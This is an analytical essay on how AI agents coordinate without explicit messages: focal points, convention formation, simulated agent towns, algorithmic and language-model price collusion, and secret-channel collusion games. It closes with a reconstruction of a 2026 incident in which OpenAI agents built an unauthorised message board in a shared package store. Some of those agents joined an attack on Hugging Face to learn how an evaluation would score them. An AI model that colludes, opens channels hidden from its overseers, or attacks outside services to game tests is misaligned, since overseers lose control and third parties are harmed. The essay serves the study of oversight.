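*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon et al., 2026) applies Thomas Schelling's game theory concept of focal points to language models. Schelling argued that people often solve coordination problems by picking a focal point, an outcome that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. For example, two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main station.

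Shared expectations can coordinate agents nearly as well as a message. Two agents that each choose at random from 26 letters pick the same one about 4% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of choosing A, they match at least 81% of the time without communicating.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing a code. In the game with two flags, the players gained nothing on average when they both stopped babbling, because each was equally likely to pick either code. If each instead has a 90% chance of picking the code in which red means "left", their codes match 82% of the time. Agents that have learned from the same texts may therefore start with a partly working code, even for signs they have never used together.

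Similar behavior between copies of a model can be mistaken for communication. Two copies might give a file the same unusual name because the model tends to choose that name, and an investigator could take the match as evidence that they had communicated. Testing a third copy that had no access to the other two would show how often such matches occur without communication.

### Why agents shorten what they say

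People who repeatedly describe the same thing to each other soon shorten the description. Someone might first describe a shape as "the one that looks like a person kneeling with both arms raised", later as "the kneeling one", and finally as "kneeler". Both people understand the short name because they remember the longer description.

Language models don't necessarily shorten their messages as an interaction goes on. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that models' messages stayed about the same length throughout. They therefore trained a model on pairs of messages to prefer the one that did better on two criteria, being understood by the listener and being short.

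In games with human listeners, the trained model shortened its messages by 41% when describing photographs, while its success rose by 16%. With tangrams, abstract figures made from geometric pieces, its messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Vaduguru and colleagues found that they needed to reward both success and brevity. When they rewarded brevity alone, the messages got shorter, but listeners understood them less well.

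Nobody chose the particular short names, but the training directly rewarded short and successful messages, so these conventions were not untrained in the sense that applies to most of the cases so far. The study is more useful as evidence of what the earlier models lacked. They had the vocabulary and could see the history of the interaction, but this was not enough to make them shorten their messages.

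*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) builds pressure into the agents' tasks. In its main scenario, a stranger who has found a sick alien called Veyru can see its symptoms but doesn't know how to treat it, while an expert doctor on the phone knows the treatments but can't see the patient (Schmidt Sciences, *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages*, 2026). They must exchange information quickly because the Veyru gets worse the longer they take. Another scenario puts agents under pressure in a game of spot the differences. By default, the agents can't run code or interact with anything outside the scenario.

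The agents developed codes that people could not understand. According to Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, this required sufficiently strong models, pressure to be efficient, and a "postmortem" stage in which the agents could agree on conventions.

The postmortem makes it much easier to introduce a code. Without it, an agent must either spend time explaining a new term during an emergency or risk using one its partner has never seen. If talking between rounds doesn't use up treatment time, the penalty for explaining, *e* in the formula above, falls to nearly zero, and a new abbreviation can be worthwhile the first time the agents use it. The postmortem also lets both agents switch to a new code together, which the robots stuck with the poison signal could not do.

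The agents' need for a postmortem also limits what the experiment shows about untrained communication. The agents chose their own words, but the designers gave them a reason to be brief and an opportunity to negotiate in plain language. Deployed agents would need to find that opportunity elsewhere, such as in a shared planning document. Anyone who wants to prevent such codes might therefore be able to do so by withholding the opportunity, provided that the agents can't improvise a replacement.

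Agents needed less help to learn a code than to invent one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that newcomers picked up an existing code just from seeing it in use, and that they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models could learn a code that only stronger models could have developed. So a weak model that fails to invent a code in an evaluation might still be able to use one in a team with a stronger model. Removing the postmortem after a code has formed might not stop the code from spreading.

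### A new language or compressed English?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as languages. They found that the codes were compositional (the meaning of a message depends on its parts and how they fit together) and morphologically productive (agents could combine pieces of words to make new ones). For example, if "ka" meant "heat" and "-lo" meant "left side", a newcomer could work out what "kalo" meant, and an agent that learned a term for "cold" could add "-lo" to it.

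These properties show that the codes were more than lists of fixed abbreviations. They don't show that the agents built a grammar from nothing, because English is also compositional and forms words from reusable parts. In much earlier research on the evolution of language, structure developed as simulated learners with simple built-in tendencies passed a code on to one another. A language model starts with thousands of examples of structured languages, and it can apply their principles to a code even if the words look unfamiliar.

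People couldn't understand the codes, but the codes could still be compressed English rather than a new language. An outsider may not understand a hospital team's notes, but a list of abbreviations would make most of them readable. If readers could likewise follow the agents' messages after studying a short glossary, "compressed English" would be a fair description. If they also had to learn new rules for word order and word formation, "language" would be more accurate.

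The agents most plausibly developed a new code built from English, given how they started and what the task rewarded. But the code's origin makes little practical difference to an overseer until someone has worked out how to read it.

### What agents have to remember

Ashery and colleagues' agents maintained a convention with a memory of five interactions, but they only needed to remember which of a few letters had worked. Agents using a code with many terms need to remember more.

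Talebirad and colleagues argue in *From Signals to Structure* (2026) that the design of an agent's memory drives the emergence of a code. In their signaling game, a sender tells a receiver which of four candidates is the target, so a receiver that guesses has a 25% chance of success. The sender must use a string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary and can't write a sentence in English. Each pair played 200 rounds, and only the sender could send messages.

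Talebirad and colleagues compared five kinds of memory. In every condition, the agents could see a window of 20 recent rounds, so differences in performance would reflect the lasting memory each condition added, not just the amount of raw history available. Most of this memory was private. In one condition, however, both agents could read, but not edit, a public table of conventions that the environment compiled from their successful rounds. This shared table removes much of the difficulty of keeping two separate memories consistent.

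The feedback also helped the agents considerably. After each round they learned the true target, which provides two bits of information when there are four equally likely candidates. Learning only whether a random guess was right would have provided about 0.81 bits, because a wrong guess still leaves three possibilities. Blythe and Fisch's objection to feedback is even stronger here, since the receiver learns exactly what the sender meant after every message. Talebirad and colleagues measured the code's properties in the last 50 rounds, when the agents had mostly stopped exploring, so the measurements describe a settled code and not how quickly a pair could start to use one.

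Agents can manage with less feedback. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that, with repeated rounds, retained history and feedback on success, some capable pairs of agents passed on a fact that their instructions told them to withhold.

### Emergence's simulated towns

In September 2026, the AI company Emergence reported that agents in its simulated towns had developed expressions of their own. The company wanted to see what agents would do if they lived together for a long time. Unlike the games above, the towns had no task that depended on a code.

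*Emergence World* (2026), the company's account of its platform and first run, compares the towns with earlier simulations. Smallville's agents lived through one to seven simulated days, and Project Sid ran in Minecraft for four hours. Emergence's first run lasted 15 days of real time. Its agents governed themselves and could decide to create or delete agents, add tools and redistribute credits. Emergence could also fill a town with copies of one model or mix several.

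The language findings come from a second run, described in SmarterArticles' critical blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026). The run placed 80 agents in eight towns for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, and the eighth used a mix. The agents had more than 120 tools, a central bank, a market for attention and a reputation system. Together they made over 850,000 model calls.

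Agents in different towns came up with different terms. Claude agents used "name-first" for taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's own name to it. OpenAI agents called a verified absence of evidence a "clean null". In the mixed town, a "cold read" was a check by someone with no stake in the result, and the phrase appeared 1,472 times. "The ledger remembers", a warning that others would consult the record of what an agent had done, appeared more than 5,000 times. If only the ten agents of one town used it, each used it about 31 times a day. Agents can hardly have learned anything new from a warning repeated that often, and SmarterArticles compares it to a stamp.

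Many of these terms concern trust and checking. SmarterArticles points out that the agents had reputations to lose, which gave them more reason than usual to discuss both. According to Baronchelli, nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. The expressions still served needs that the designers had built into the town.

The most widely reported figures are the shares of messages that human reviewers could not follow. In the first days of the run, these reached about 55% for Gemini agents, 50% for OpenAI agents, over 40% for Claude agents and about 20% for DeepSeek agents. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

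News coverage made this sound more deliberate. Euronews called the language secret in the title *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), and Fernández de Lis's title, *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026), also suggests a motive. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) uses the milder word "dialects". Fernández de Lis also mentions episodes of deliberate deception, but agents that deceived someone during the experiment did not necessarily invent their vocabulary to do so. Baronchelli thinks the evidence establishes neither a wholly new language nor any intent to conceal what the agents said to each other.

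SmarterArticles argues that the agents were compressing English. This fits terms like "cold read", which replaces a whole clause with two words. It fits less well with one of the post's own examples, in which a Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The agent was using a shared metaphor in which "cold hands" are independent reviewers. The plain version, "a paper that three independent reviewers checked and that improved each time", is one word shorter.

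Baronchelli distinguishes compressed messages and shared metaphors from messages full of technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. If jargon of this kind makes up a large part of the unreadable messages, the other agents may not have understood them either. The share of messages that people can't follow is therefore a poor measure of how much agents communicate beyond human understanding. Replacing "cold read" in a saved conversation, first with "independent check" and then with an unrelated phrase, would show whether the term mattered to the agent reading it.

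The figures also lack a baseline. A shared vocabulary takes time to build up, so if it were the main reason messages were hard to read, they should have been readable on the first day and harder to read later. Shares of hard-to-read messages were around half within the first days, which could partly reflect how the models ordinarily write long messages to other agents. Reviewers would have to read messages the same models wrote before interacting with other agents to tell how much the interaction contributed.

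The comparison between models is even less certain. *Emergence World* describes the choice of model as a controlled experimental variable, and the company did vary it deliberately, but it ran each town only once, as Baronchelli notes. Ten agents that read each other's messages for 16 days are not ten independent observations, because a phrase one agent coins can spread to all the others. The gap between Gemini's 55% and DeepSeek's 20% could come from the models or from which phrases happened to spread in each town. As of late September, Emergence had published replays and configuration files but not the full transcripts that outsiders would need to recount the terms.

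The towns show that agents can develop shared expressions without a game that rewards them for matching, but not which conditions were necessary. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that pressure toward efficiency was essential in their scenario, but the towns had no comparable emergency. The market for attention may have encouraged short or memorable phrases, but Emergence did not run the same town without it.

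Training can also lead agents away from ordinary English. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate over a set of items, rewarding them for good deals but not for grammatical English. According to SmarterArticles, the agents drifted into repetitive strings that earned good scores but read like nonsense. The researchers changed the training to keep the messages humanlike, and news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in a panic over its secret language. Because the training had changed the models' parameters, the agents would have used the odd phrasing again in a new conversation. By contrast, an expression that agents pick up from each other in a simulated town should disappear when they lose their memories and messages, unless it was already part of the model's usual style.

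Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, draws a more careful conclusion than the headlines did. He says that people may be able to observe agents without being able to understand them. The reviewers had access to every message in the towns but could not tell what many of them meant. Since they knew which texts were messages, the towns contained no covert channel in the sense used here.

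## Collusion with and without messages

The agents in the naming game and in Emergence's towns could develop shared expressions without making anyone worse off, but collusion has a victim. Economic theory and experiments with pricing programs show that sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, although sellers who want to fix a price would usually have to discuss it.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

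Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every month. The first number in each cell is seller A's monthly profit and the second is seller B's.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
|---|---|---|
| A charges high | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| A charges low | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If they compete for only one month, each seller earns more with the low price whatever the other does. Both charge it and earn 6, although they could have earned 10. Promising each other to charge the high price wouldn't help, because the promise would be cheap talk and each seller would gain by breaking it.

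If they compete month after month, a seller also has to consider how its rival will respond. Suppose both charge the high price until one undercuts the other, then both charge the low price for two months before going back to the high one. Undercutting brings in an extra 5 at once but costs 4 in each of the next two months. If the sellers value each month's profit at 90% of the previous month's, the price war costs

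4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² = 6.84,

so undercutting doesn't pay. A one-month war would cost only 3.6, which is too little to deter anyone. If the sellers value each month's profit at half the previous month's, even a permanent war would cost only 4. The threat is credible because a seller whose rival charges the low price does best to charge it too.

The sellers must also notice a price cut quickly. If the rival takes two months to react, the undercutter gains 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, and a two-month price war after that costs it only about 6.2.

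Prices can therefore partly replace messages. When a seller cuts its price to win customers, the cut is a cue to its rival, but a cut made to punish the rival is closer to a signal because it is meant to change what the rival charges next.

The threat of a price war keeps sellers from undercutting each other once prices are high, but it doesn't explain how prices rise. Charging the low price forever is also stable, much like babbling in a signaling game. Messages could help sellers start charging more and choose the same price.

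### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such threats on their own. Two programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market, with no channel between them and no prior knowledge of the market. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate of how much every price would earn in the long run. After each period it updated one of these estimates:

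new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. This method is called Q-learning. The programs set random prices at first and gradually experimented less.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the profit gain,

Δ = (π − π*N*)/(π*M* − π*N*),

where π is the average profit per firm, π*N* is the profit under competition, and π*M* is the profit if one owner controlled both firms. In the example above, sellers earning 6 each would have a profit gain of 0, and sellers earning 10 each would have a gain of 100%. The programs' average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for all the learning speeds and amounts of experimentation that the researchers tried. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%.

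High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which programs without memory raised prices even though they had no way to punish a price cut.

To rule this out, they forced one program to undercut the other for a single period and then let it return to its learned strategy. The other program cut its own price in response, and prices typically took five to seven periods to recover. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, whatever the size of the original cut. The punishment made undercutting unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

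After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. A simple drift back to their usual prices would not explain the further cuts. The program that had undercut its rival also kept its price low in the next period, even though the rival's last price had been high, so it seems to have learned to expect retaliation.

Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish price cuts, made only modest profit gains. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor δ, the weight placed on future profits, to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the limited choice of prices. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high in the main experiment.

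### Slow learning and favorable conditions

Critics doubt that real firms would use such programs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, summarize two common objections: the programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them.

In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle on a strategy. If they changed prices every five minutes, this would take about eight years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits rose above the competitive level long before learning ended, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first.

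Researchers tested how useful prior training would be by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. But the new pairs then raised their profits quickly and settled in less than a tenth of the original time, so prior training shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

Calvano and colleagues found that each trained program typically earned within about 0.2% of the most it could have earned against its partner. They conclude that a clever opponent would have little room to exploit it. That conclusion seems too strong, because they tested each program only against the partner it trained with, and a new opponent could behave differently.

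The result also held in markets less favorable to collusion, though often more weakly. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random, and undercutting was then profitable in a sizable share of cases. But Calvano and colleagues tested these complications one at a time, and a real market may combine several.

### Language models that avoid price wars

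Fish and colleagues argue that language models escape both objections, since they need no extra training to set prices and cope well with unfamiliar situations. In the August 2026 version of their study, each firm in the same simulated market used GPT-4 to set its prices. In every period, each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written for itself. It could communicate with its competitor only through its prices, and its instructions did not suggest colluding.

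The experiment compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second added that setting a lower price than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Prices ended up above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, but they were considerably higher under the first, where profits were close to monopoly levels. Under the second, the average price was 1.69, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. On Calvano and colleagues' scale, the second group's profit gain was about 55%. When Fish and colleagues asked the agents under the first instructions whether lower prices sell more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. The sentence therefore seems to have changed what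 the agents paid attention to more than what they knew.

A February 2026 rerun used GPT-5.2 and the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the profits correspond to a gain of about 43%. Collusive pricing persisted in this much newer model, though profits were no longer close to the monopoly level. The agents' memory also worked differently, so the fall in profits may not be due to the model alone.

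The effect of wording is hard to predict. Agents told to prefer earlier profits set almost the same prices and wrote about price wars more often, even though a future price war should have mattered less to them. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when they mentioned that higher bids win more often.

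Fear of a price war is part of the explanation. Fish and colleagues reset saved runs to an earlier point, erased an agent's insights, and replaced its plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set prices 0.039 higher on average. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. The researchers erased the insights each time, so the erasure can't explain both the rise and the fall. Each effect is modest, about 5% of the monopoly markup.

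The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker than for the Q-learning programs. Under the first instructions, a competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent in the next period. Under the second, the response was about a fifth as large. When the researchers paired agents with different instructions, the agent that had been told lower prices increase sales volume charged less and earned more than its rival. The threat of retaliation was evidently too weak to make undercutting unprofitable. High prices may have depended more on the agents' caution than on that threat.

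*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) raises another difficulty for the price-war explanation. Prices ranged from near the monopoly level to the competitive level, depending on the agents' setup. Agents that could see their rivals' prices and received summaries of past prices were among those that ended up competing. Yet in the two-seller example, seeing the rival's price makes it easier to punish a price cut, which should help keep prices high. The summaries may have mattered more than seeing rivals' prices, or the agents may have used those prices to undercut their rivals.

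### When both fuel stations buy the software

Simulations can't show whether pricing programs have raised prices for real customers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines this question at German fuel stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behavior that suggests automated pricing, such as frequent price changes. They looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's pricing pattern changed abruptly. Most breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method, but some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons.

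Stations that adopt software may also differ from those that don't. An owner might buy it because business is improving, in which case the station's margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because a headquarters that decides for a whole chain is less likely to be responding to conditions in one town.

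Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. If the gains had come from better estimates of what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 28%, according to an early version of the study by Assad and colleagues. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

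The data don't show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or their suppliers designed them to avoid price wars. Two stations could also have bought software from the same company, which then coordinated their prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article about the same research, discusses this arrangement, in which the supplier is the hub and the stations are the spokes. Station owners might even have agreed on prices in person. Researchers can't tell from price records alone what the owners intended or whether anyone exchanged messages. They also couldn't make one station cut its price and watch the other respond, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs.

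### What a channel adds for sellers

If sellers can collude without messages, finding messages in a cartel doesn't show that the messages caused the collusion. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with two runs in which three pricing agents could also talk. In one, the agents agreed on a price of 15 in the first turn. In the other, they raised their prices in steps, each matching the others, and took until the tenth turn to reach the same price. But the agents in the second run also announced their price increases, so that run doesn't show what would have happened without messages.

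*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message one another once per round with ten in which they couldn't. The instructions didn't suggest using the channel to collude. In each session, five sellers and five buyers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90.

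With the channel, the sellers planned to coordinate more often, asked for more than $90, and moved their prices closer together. But higher asking prices harm buyers only if buyers pay them.

| | Sellers could chat | Sellers could not chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06 to $92.87 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% interval | $381 to $521 | $385 to $919 |

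The intervals overlap for both measures, so the experiment doesn't establish that chat raised the price buyers paid or changed total profit. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that the sellers who chatted sold roughly 43 lots, compared with 79 for those who didn't. The sellers who chatted may have coordinated on prices too high for many buyers. Chat increased attempts to collude, but the evidence that they succeeded is weak.

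Pressure from management had a larger effect on prices. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26. It stayed almost as high when an overseer was also reading the sellers' messages. But a seller under that threat has its own reason to hold out for a high price, so the increase may not have come from collusion.

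A cartel needs a way to deter cheating if it is to last, and the agents' messages may not provide one. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), two trading agents with a message channel often used it to propose acting together, but never to threaten a rival that traded more than agreed. An agent can also make a threat implicitly through how it trades, so the lack of threats in the messages doesn't prove that there were none. Still, a proposal to cooperate doesn't by itself show an overseer that either agent has a reason to keep to it.

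### Private channels in teams and games

Sellers are meant to compete, but agents can also collude against their own teammates. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software work, and told them to maximize the team's total reward. They then gave two members a private channel and compared the results with teams that had only a public one.

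They measured each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of its teammates minus its own. An increase in this advantage means the pair did better relative to the rest of the team.

When the pair had no instruction to favor each other, the advantage rose in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence, because if the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to move up or down, 11 or more would still rise about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models. By chance, 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time. A reason to collude seems to have mattered more than a private channel.

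The pair could also gain an advantage innocently, because two agents with an extra channel may organize themselves better. In one exchange from the private channel, an agent says which task it is taking and suggests that its partner choose another, so that they don't duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and additional communication. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone could read would help to distinguish the two.

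Messages were also a poor guide to what agents did. When the pair had no instruction to collude, a language model that rated the conversations for collusion gave clearly higher scores in only two of the 19 models. In other cases, agents planned to collude but often didn't act on the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across models, higher ratings weren't associated with a larger advantage. Someone who reads only the messages could therefore miss agents that gain at others' expense and accuse agents that only talk about doing so.

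In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) come closest to separating messages from a shared plan. They offered agents in two games a choice of two secret tools, either a private channel to a partner or a hint that both partners could read. The hint added no messages between the partners. An alliance formed only if both agents accepted.

Ten of 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described them as secret and unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When the offer didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. Accepting an ally in a game doesn't necessarily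 mean an agent would help cheat customers, but the results show that an agent's refusal of a tool under one description is weak evidence of how it will respond to another.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four smaller models play Liar's Bar to see what the tools did. In this game, players put cards face down and claim they match a target card, and the next player may challenge the claim. With the private channel, allies' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. About three quarters of the messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner, and about four fifths revealed the sender's cards.

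The hint told allies to do much the same: spare each other and challenge the other players. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly total scores were spread among the players, with 1 meaning all scores were equal.

| | No secret tool | Shared hint | Private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |

In Liar's Bar, the hint had about a third of the channel's effect, so a shared plan produced some of the inequality without any messages between the allies. The channel probably added more because the allies could also tell each other which cards they held.

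In Cleanup, players collect apples and have to keep a river clean so that more will grow. The hint's effect was more than half as large as the channel's, even though allies had the hint for only ten of the 20 games and the channel for 15. Per game, the two effects were similar. Messages may have added less in Cleanup because all players could see the whole board, which left allies with less private information to exchange.

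Together, these experiments suggest that messages help agents collude by supplying a plan or information that the agents lack. If the agents already have both, messages may accompany the collusion without helping it. An instruction from a shared supplier could give several pricing agents a common plan, as the hint did, without the agents having to contact each other.

### What the law counts as an agreement

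Competition law usually prohibits collusion only when firms have an agreement. In the United States, the main federal ban on cartels covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. European Union law also covers "concerted practices", which need not involve a formal agreement but do require more than firms adapting to each other's prices. Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements and is lenient toward tacit collusion, partly because people find it hard to sustain.

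Some uses of algorithms fit the existing rules. If managers agree on a price and have software enforce it, they have formed an ordinary cartel. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues say that algorithms can facilitate collusion without raising any genuinely new legal issue. Shared software is legally riskier for firms than software they choose independently. A law firm that Fish and colleagues cite calls it a red flag to adopt a program on the understanding that competitors will use it too and that it will help stabilize prices.

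The harder case is in Calvano's and Fish's experiments, where separate programs arrive at high prices without any agreement. Fish and colleagues show how this could happen to merchants acting in good faith. When asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion, ChatGPT answered no, although a model from the same family had colluded in the experiments. In the August 2026 version of their study, they still discuss regulating such agents as something for the future.

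Enforcers have nevertheless warned firms against blaming their software. In May 2026, Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company can't claim to have a serious compliance program if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. His speech concerned what prosecutors expect of companies and did not make high prices illegal without an agreement.

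Enforcers who focus on agreement can end up pursuing the less harmful case. The auction sellers left written evidence of coordination but may not have gained from it. The Q-learning programs left no messages, yet they earned most of the extra profit a monopoly would make. If two firms' agents agree on a price in a chat that neither firm knew about, a court would also have to decide whether the firms themselves had agreed.

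Calvano and colleagues suggest that enforcers could subpoena a suspect program and test it in a simulation of its market. They could force a price cut and see whether the program retaliates, which they can't do with a human manager. For a language-model agent, they would also need its exact instructions and the notes it had written for itself, because a single sentence in either can change the prices it sets.

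## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in 2026

OpenAI's agents built their message board without a private channel or a shared hint like those researchers gave agents in the team and card-game experiments. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26, 2026. The same day, METR published an independent investigation by two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

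The agents' sandboxes often had no internet access, so agents installed software packages from Artifactory, a store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many agents shared one login for it, and files stayed in the store after the agents that wrote them had stopped running.

### From a stray file to a request

The first file an agent is known to have written to the store dates from April 20. On May 8, during a training run, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. It spent a long time looking for a workaround and accidentally left a file in the store. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), a press account of a talk by OpenAI staff, dates the origin of the incident one day earlier.

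The stray file was at most a cue. Another agent could have inferred from it that someone else was using the store, but the agent that left it did not write it for that purpose, and OpenAI does not report that anyone reacted to it.

On May 12, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, so it left a note asking others to upload it. This note was the first known signal in the store, though the agent doubted it would work. It added "but likely no" after considering a note in the reasoning that OpenAI published.

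Leaving the note made sense anyway. If a note costs *c* to write and has a probability *p* of bringing help worth *b*, it is worth leaving when

*pb* > *c*.

If a note has a 2% chance of bringing help worth 1, the note is worth up to 0.02. An agent that is making progress might lose more than that by stopping to write, but one that is completely stuck has almost nothing better to do, so even a very unlikely reply justifies the effort.

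OpenAI does not say whether anyone answered. The next day, another agent from the same experiment needed the same file but searched the web for it. Other agents exploring the store found notes of this kind on May 13 and began to add their own. By May 26, agents were communicating through the board, both posting information and acting on it.

### The shutdown and the new board

On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use made the store unavailable. OpenAI took it offline the next day and began using a rebuilt version on July 6, which erased the board.

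OpenAI had tightened access to the store, but agents in different sandboxes could still reach it and see what others left there. On July 7, the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, including ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent.

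By 17:00 UTC on July 8, some of these agents were exchanging messages through the store again. About five hours later, an agent that did not know about these messages started what became the main board. METR's reconstruction of that agent's actions is the incident's clearest record of how a first signal arose.

The agent could see traces of other agents' downloads in the store. It had also discovered that it could create folders, and for seven hours it did so only to test what the store allowed. It then concluded that its task was impossible because the weakness it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. It reasoned that other agents might have the same or a related task, and that it could write to them in folder names. It described the problem and asked for ideas in the name of the next folder it created.

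Agents created folders as tests in the afternoon and as messages in the evening. This may explain why OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 UTC, about seven hours before METR's time for the first message on the main board. The two times are consistent if OpenAI counted the first test folder.

A dog's bared teeth are a cue that comes from the sender's own behavior. On the message board, the cues came from the future audience, and the sender learned from them that there was someone to write to. The sender did not have to wait for anyone to react first, as Quinn's robots did for about a hundred generations. The sequence OpenAI found in training, in which an agent's notes to itself attract other agents, is more like the dog's case.

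Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board, not counting files. The board's founder seems to have thought that the others had all discovered messaging at the same time, rather than getting the idea from its message.

The other agents understood the founder's message at once, although it was only a few abbreviated words. METR suggests that instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks share a lot of context without having to state it. This shared context resembles the focal points that let two copies of a model pick the same letter.

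Agents started two boards within hours, apparently independently, so the main board was probably not the idea of one unusual agent. But agents that run the same model are not fully independent, because they share the habits it learned in training.

Forlini writes that the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which then began to work together, but according to OpenAI's report, the company launched the agents in separate runs and they found each other. The difference matters because an agent that starts its own helpers normally has a permitted way to talk to them. Forlini also quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as "not so surprised", since many companies now build agents to collaborate. His remark fits the wider trend, but these agents had no permission to collaborate.

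### How many agents took part

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents, 1,200 would be 6% of them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

METR sorted the posts by the labels that agents put at the start of their messages and by other patterns in the text.

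| Kind of post | Number, July 7–13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as HOLD or GO | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The coordination share is probably too low because METR counted a message that began with a label for "reply" as information, even if it went on to give another agent an order. At least 24,778 messages were replies that named their sender or addressee, so much of the traffic was conversation rather than announcements.

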